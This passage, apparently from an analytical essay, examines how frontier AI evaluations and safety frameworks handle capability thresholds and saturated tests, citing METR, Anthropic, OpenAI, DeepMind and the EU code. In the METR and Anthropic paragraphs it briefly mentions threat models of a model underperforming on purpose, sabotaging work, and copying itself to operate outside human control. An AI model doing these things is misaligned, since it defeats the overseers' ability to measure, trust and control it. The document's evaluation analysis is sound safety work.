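Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slower development could delay any release. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A developer can include delays and overhead like these when estimating the loss from a false alarm.

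In August 2025, METR cleared GPT-5 after using the model's time horizon to judge whether it could carry out any of METR's three main threat scenarios. METR also concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or through a model copying itself and operating out of human control. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, well inside the range of METR's task suite, so the conclusion did not depend on extending the curve very far.

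METR also checked whether its measurements reflected GPT-5's real capability. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, although this check relies on the developer's own account. Both checks address errors that confidence intervals do not cover.

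When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the earlier clearance to it. METR found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend, and no risk-relevant changes in the model's design, training incentives or access. This is a sound way to reuse a clearance, but it will not work for long. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an upper limit of 350 minutes grows to more than 18 hours in six months, beyond the 16-hour limit that METR later posted for its suite. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

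### What the written frameworks require

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for better tools and fine-tuning that outsiders could apply. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A saturated test therefore led to stronger safeguards unless other evidence made the case. The company would then test the model against the next higher threshold.

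Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required such a risk case only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic was following part of its fallback rule even though it had officially judged the model to be below the threshold.

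Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers whose models are above a threshold make a "strong argument" for safety, with more monitoring, restrictions and evidence about a model's behavior as risk becomes harder to rule out. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

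The wording of the automated research threshold has changed too. Anthropic now considers it met "if we determine" that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, plausibly because of automation. This wording comes close to requiring proof that the threshold has been crossed. A saturated test is now one piece of evidence in a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and no longer triggers safeguards by itself.

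OpenAI's 2025 framework sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests. If a model stays below them, the company's safety advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the model exceeds them, the group can recommend safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The framework's rules on measurement do not mention saturated tests, but a model that saturates a test has usually passed its indicative threshold, which at least prompts a review. The larger gap is that the group can clear a model that scores just below a threshold, however uncertain the score is. Astra was treated more cautiously than these rules require.

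In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued for a heavier burden on developers, who should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a full safety case, the kind of structured argument that the nuclear and aviation industries use, but concedes that AI makes such arguments harder to establish rigorously.

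The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* build a margin into the company's early-warning tests. The company sets an alert threshold to flag models that might reach a critical level of capability before the next round of testing. A model that saturates the test has passed this threshold. The company then assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, but passing the threshold does not automatically trigger a particular safeguard.

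Signatories to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define risk tiers by capability and decide beforehand which risks are acceptable. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for the limits of their evaluations. A saturated test is one such limit, so it should widen the margin, but each company decides how large the margin is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a single process for the systemic risks in EU law and the catastrophic risks in California's frontier AI law.

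### Would the alarm ever stop?

If tests keep running out of hard tasks, a developer that has to show its models are below a threshold may never be able to do so again. A warning that every new model triggers carries no information, and people will start to ignore it. Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in 2025, when it noted that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

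A permanent alarm is tolerable when safeguards impose little burden, because the developer can make them standard and stop arguing about each model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, partly takes this approach by describing protections for every stage, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release. The threshold decision then matters mainly for the most burdensome measures.

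The objection is strong for those measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but a company is more likely to change the rule than to accept a halt that lasts until somebody writes a better test. It would help to match the response to the probability, with further testing at a low probability, tighter access and monitoring at a higher one, and a halt only when there is positive evidence of the capability. Each step has its own cost ratio, so each should have its own limit on *P*.

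### Who gains from a weak test?

If a developer needs safeguards only after somebody proves that a model has the capability, it has little reason to pay for long tasks. If it must instead show that the model is below the threshold, a weak test hurts the developer, which is the best practical argument for this requirement. In the invented example, ten good tasks could spare it a false alarm nearly half the time.

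Even with the burden of proof reversed, a developer may still have an incentive to set up the model badly, choose a task type on which it does poorly, or assume a convenient slope. The evaluator should therefore fix the tasks, curve, prior and cost ratio before seeing the results, and somebody outside the company should be able to check them. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold. A model that Anthropic wrongly clears would not trigger that requirement, although the trust that helps govern the company can request a review at any time.

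### Thresholds that are not in hours

The decision in the worked example was possible only because the threshold was a specific number of hours, 160. For real thresholds, such as the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job or attack well-protected systems, the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is largely a judgement about what the test results mean.

A developer can avoid this problem by setting a checkpoint in the test's own units, well below the real threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a model as below both thresholds for AI research if it could not yet perform a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Evaluators had enough tasks of that length to measure success directly, and they did not need to know how many hours corresponded to a researcher's job, only that it was more than eight. However, a checkpoint can only show that a model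 is below the threshold if the model fails it. Once models pass, the developer needs a new checkpoint at a longer task length and enough tasks to test it.

Outsiders also need to know what happens above each threshold. A critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had said Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards without having publicly defined them, although its 2023 policy had promised a definition by then. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Its 2025 policy gave the company something to test against by describing the next capability thresholds, but only in words such as "substantially uplift" a state's weapons program. Outsiders could not use those words to calculate how far below the threshold Opus 4 was, or what test result would have changed Anthropic's decision.
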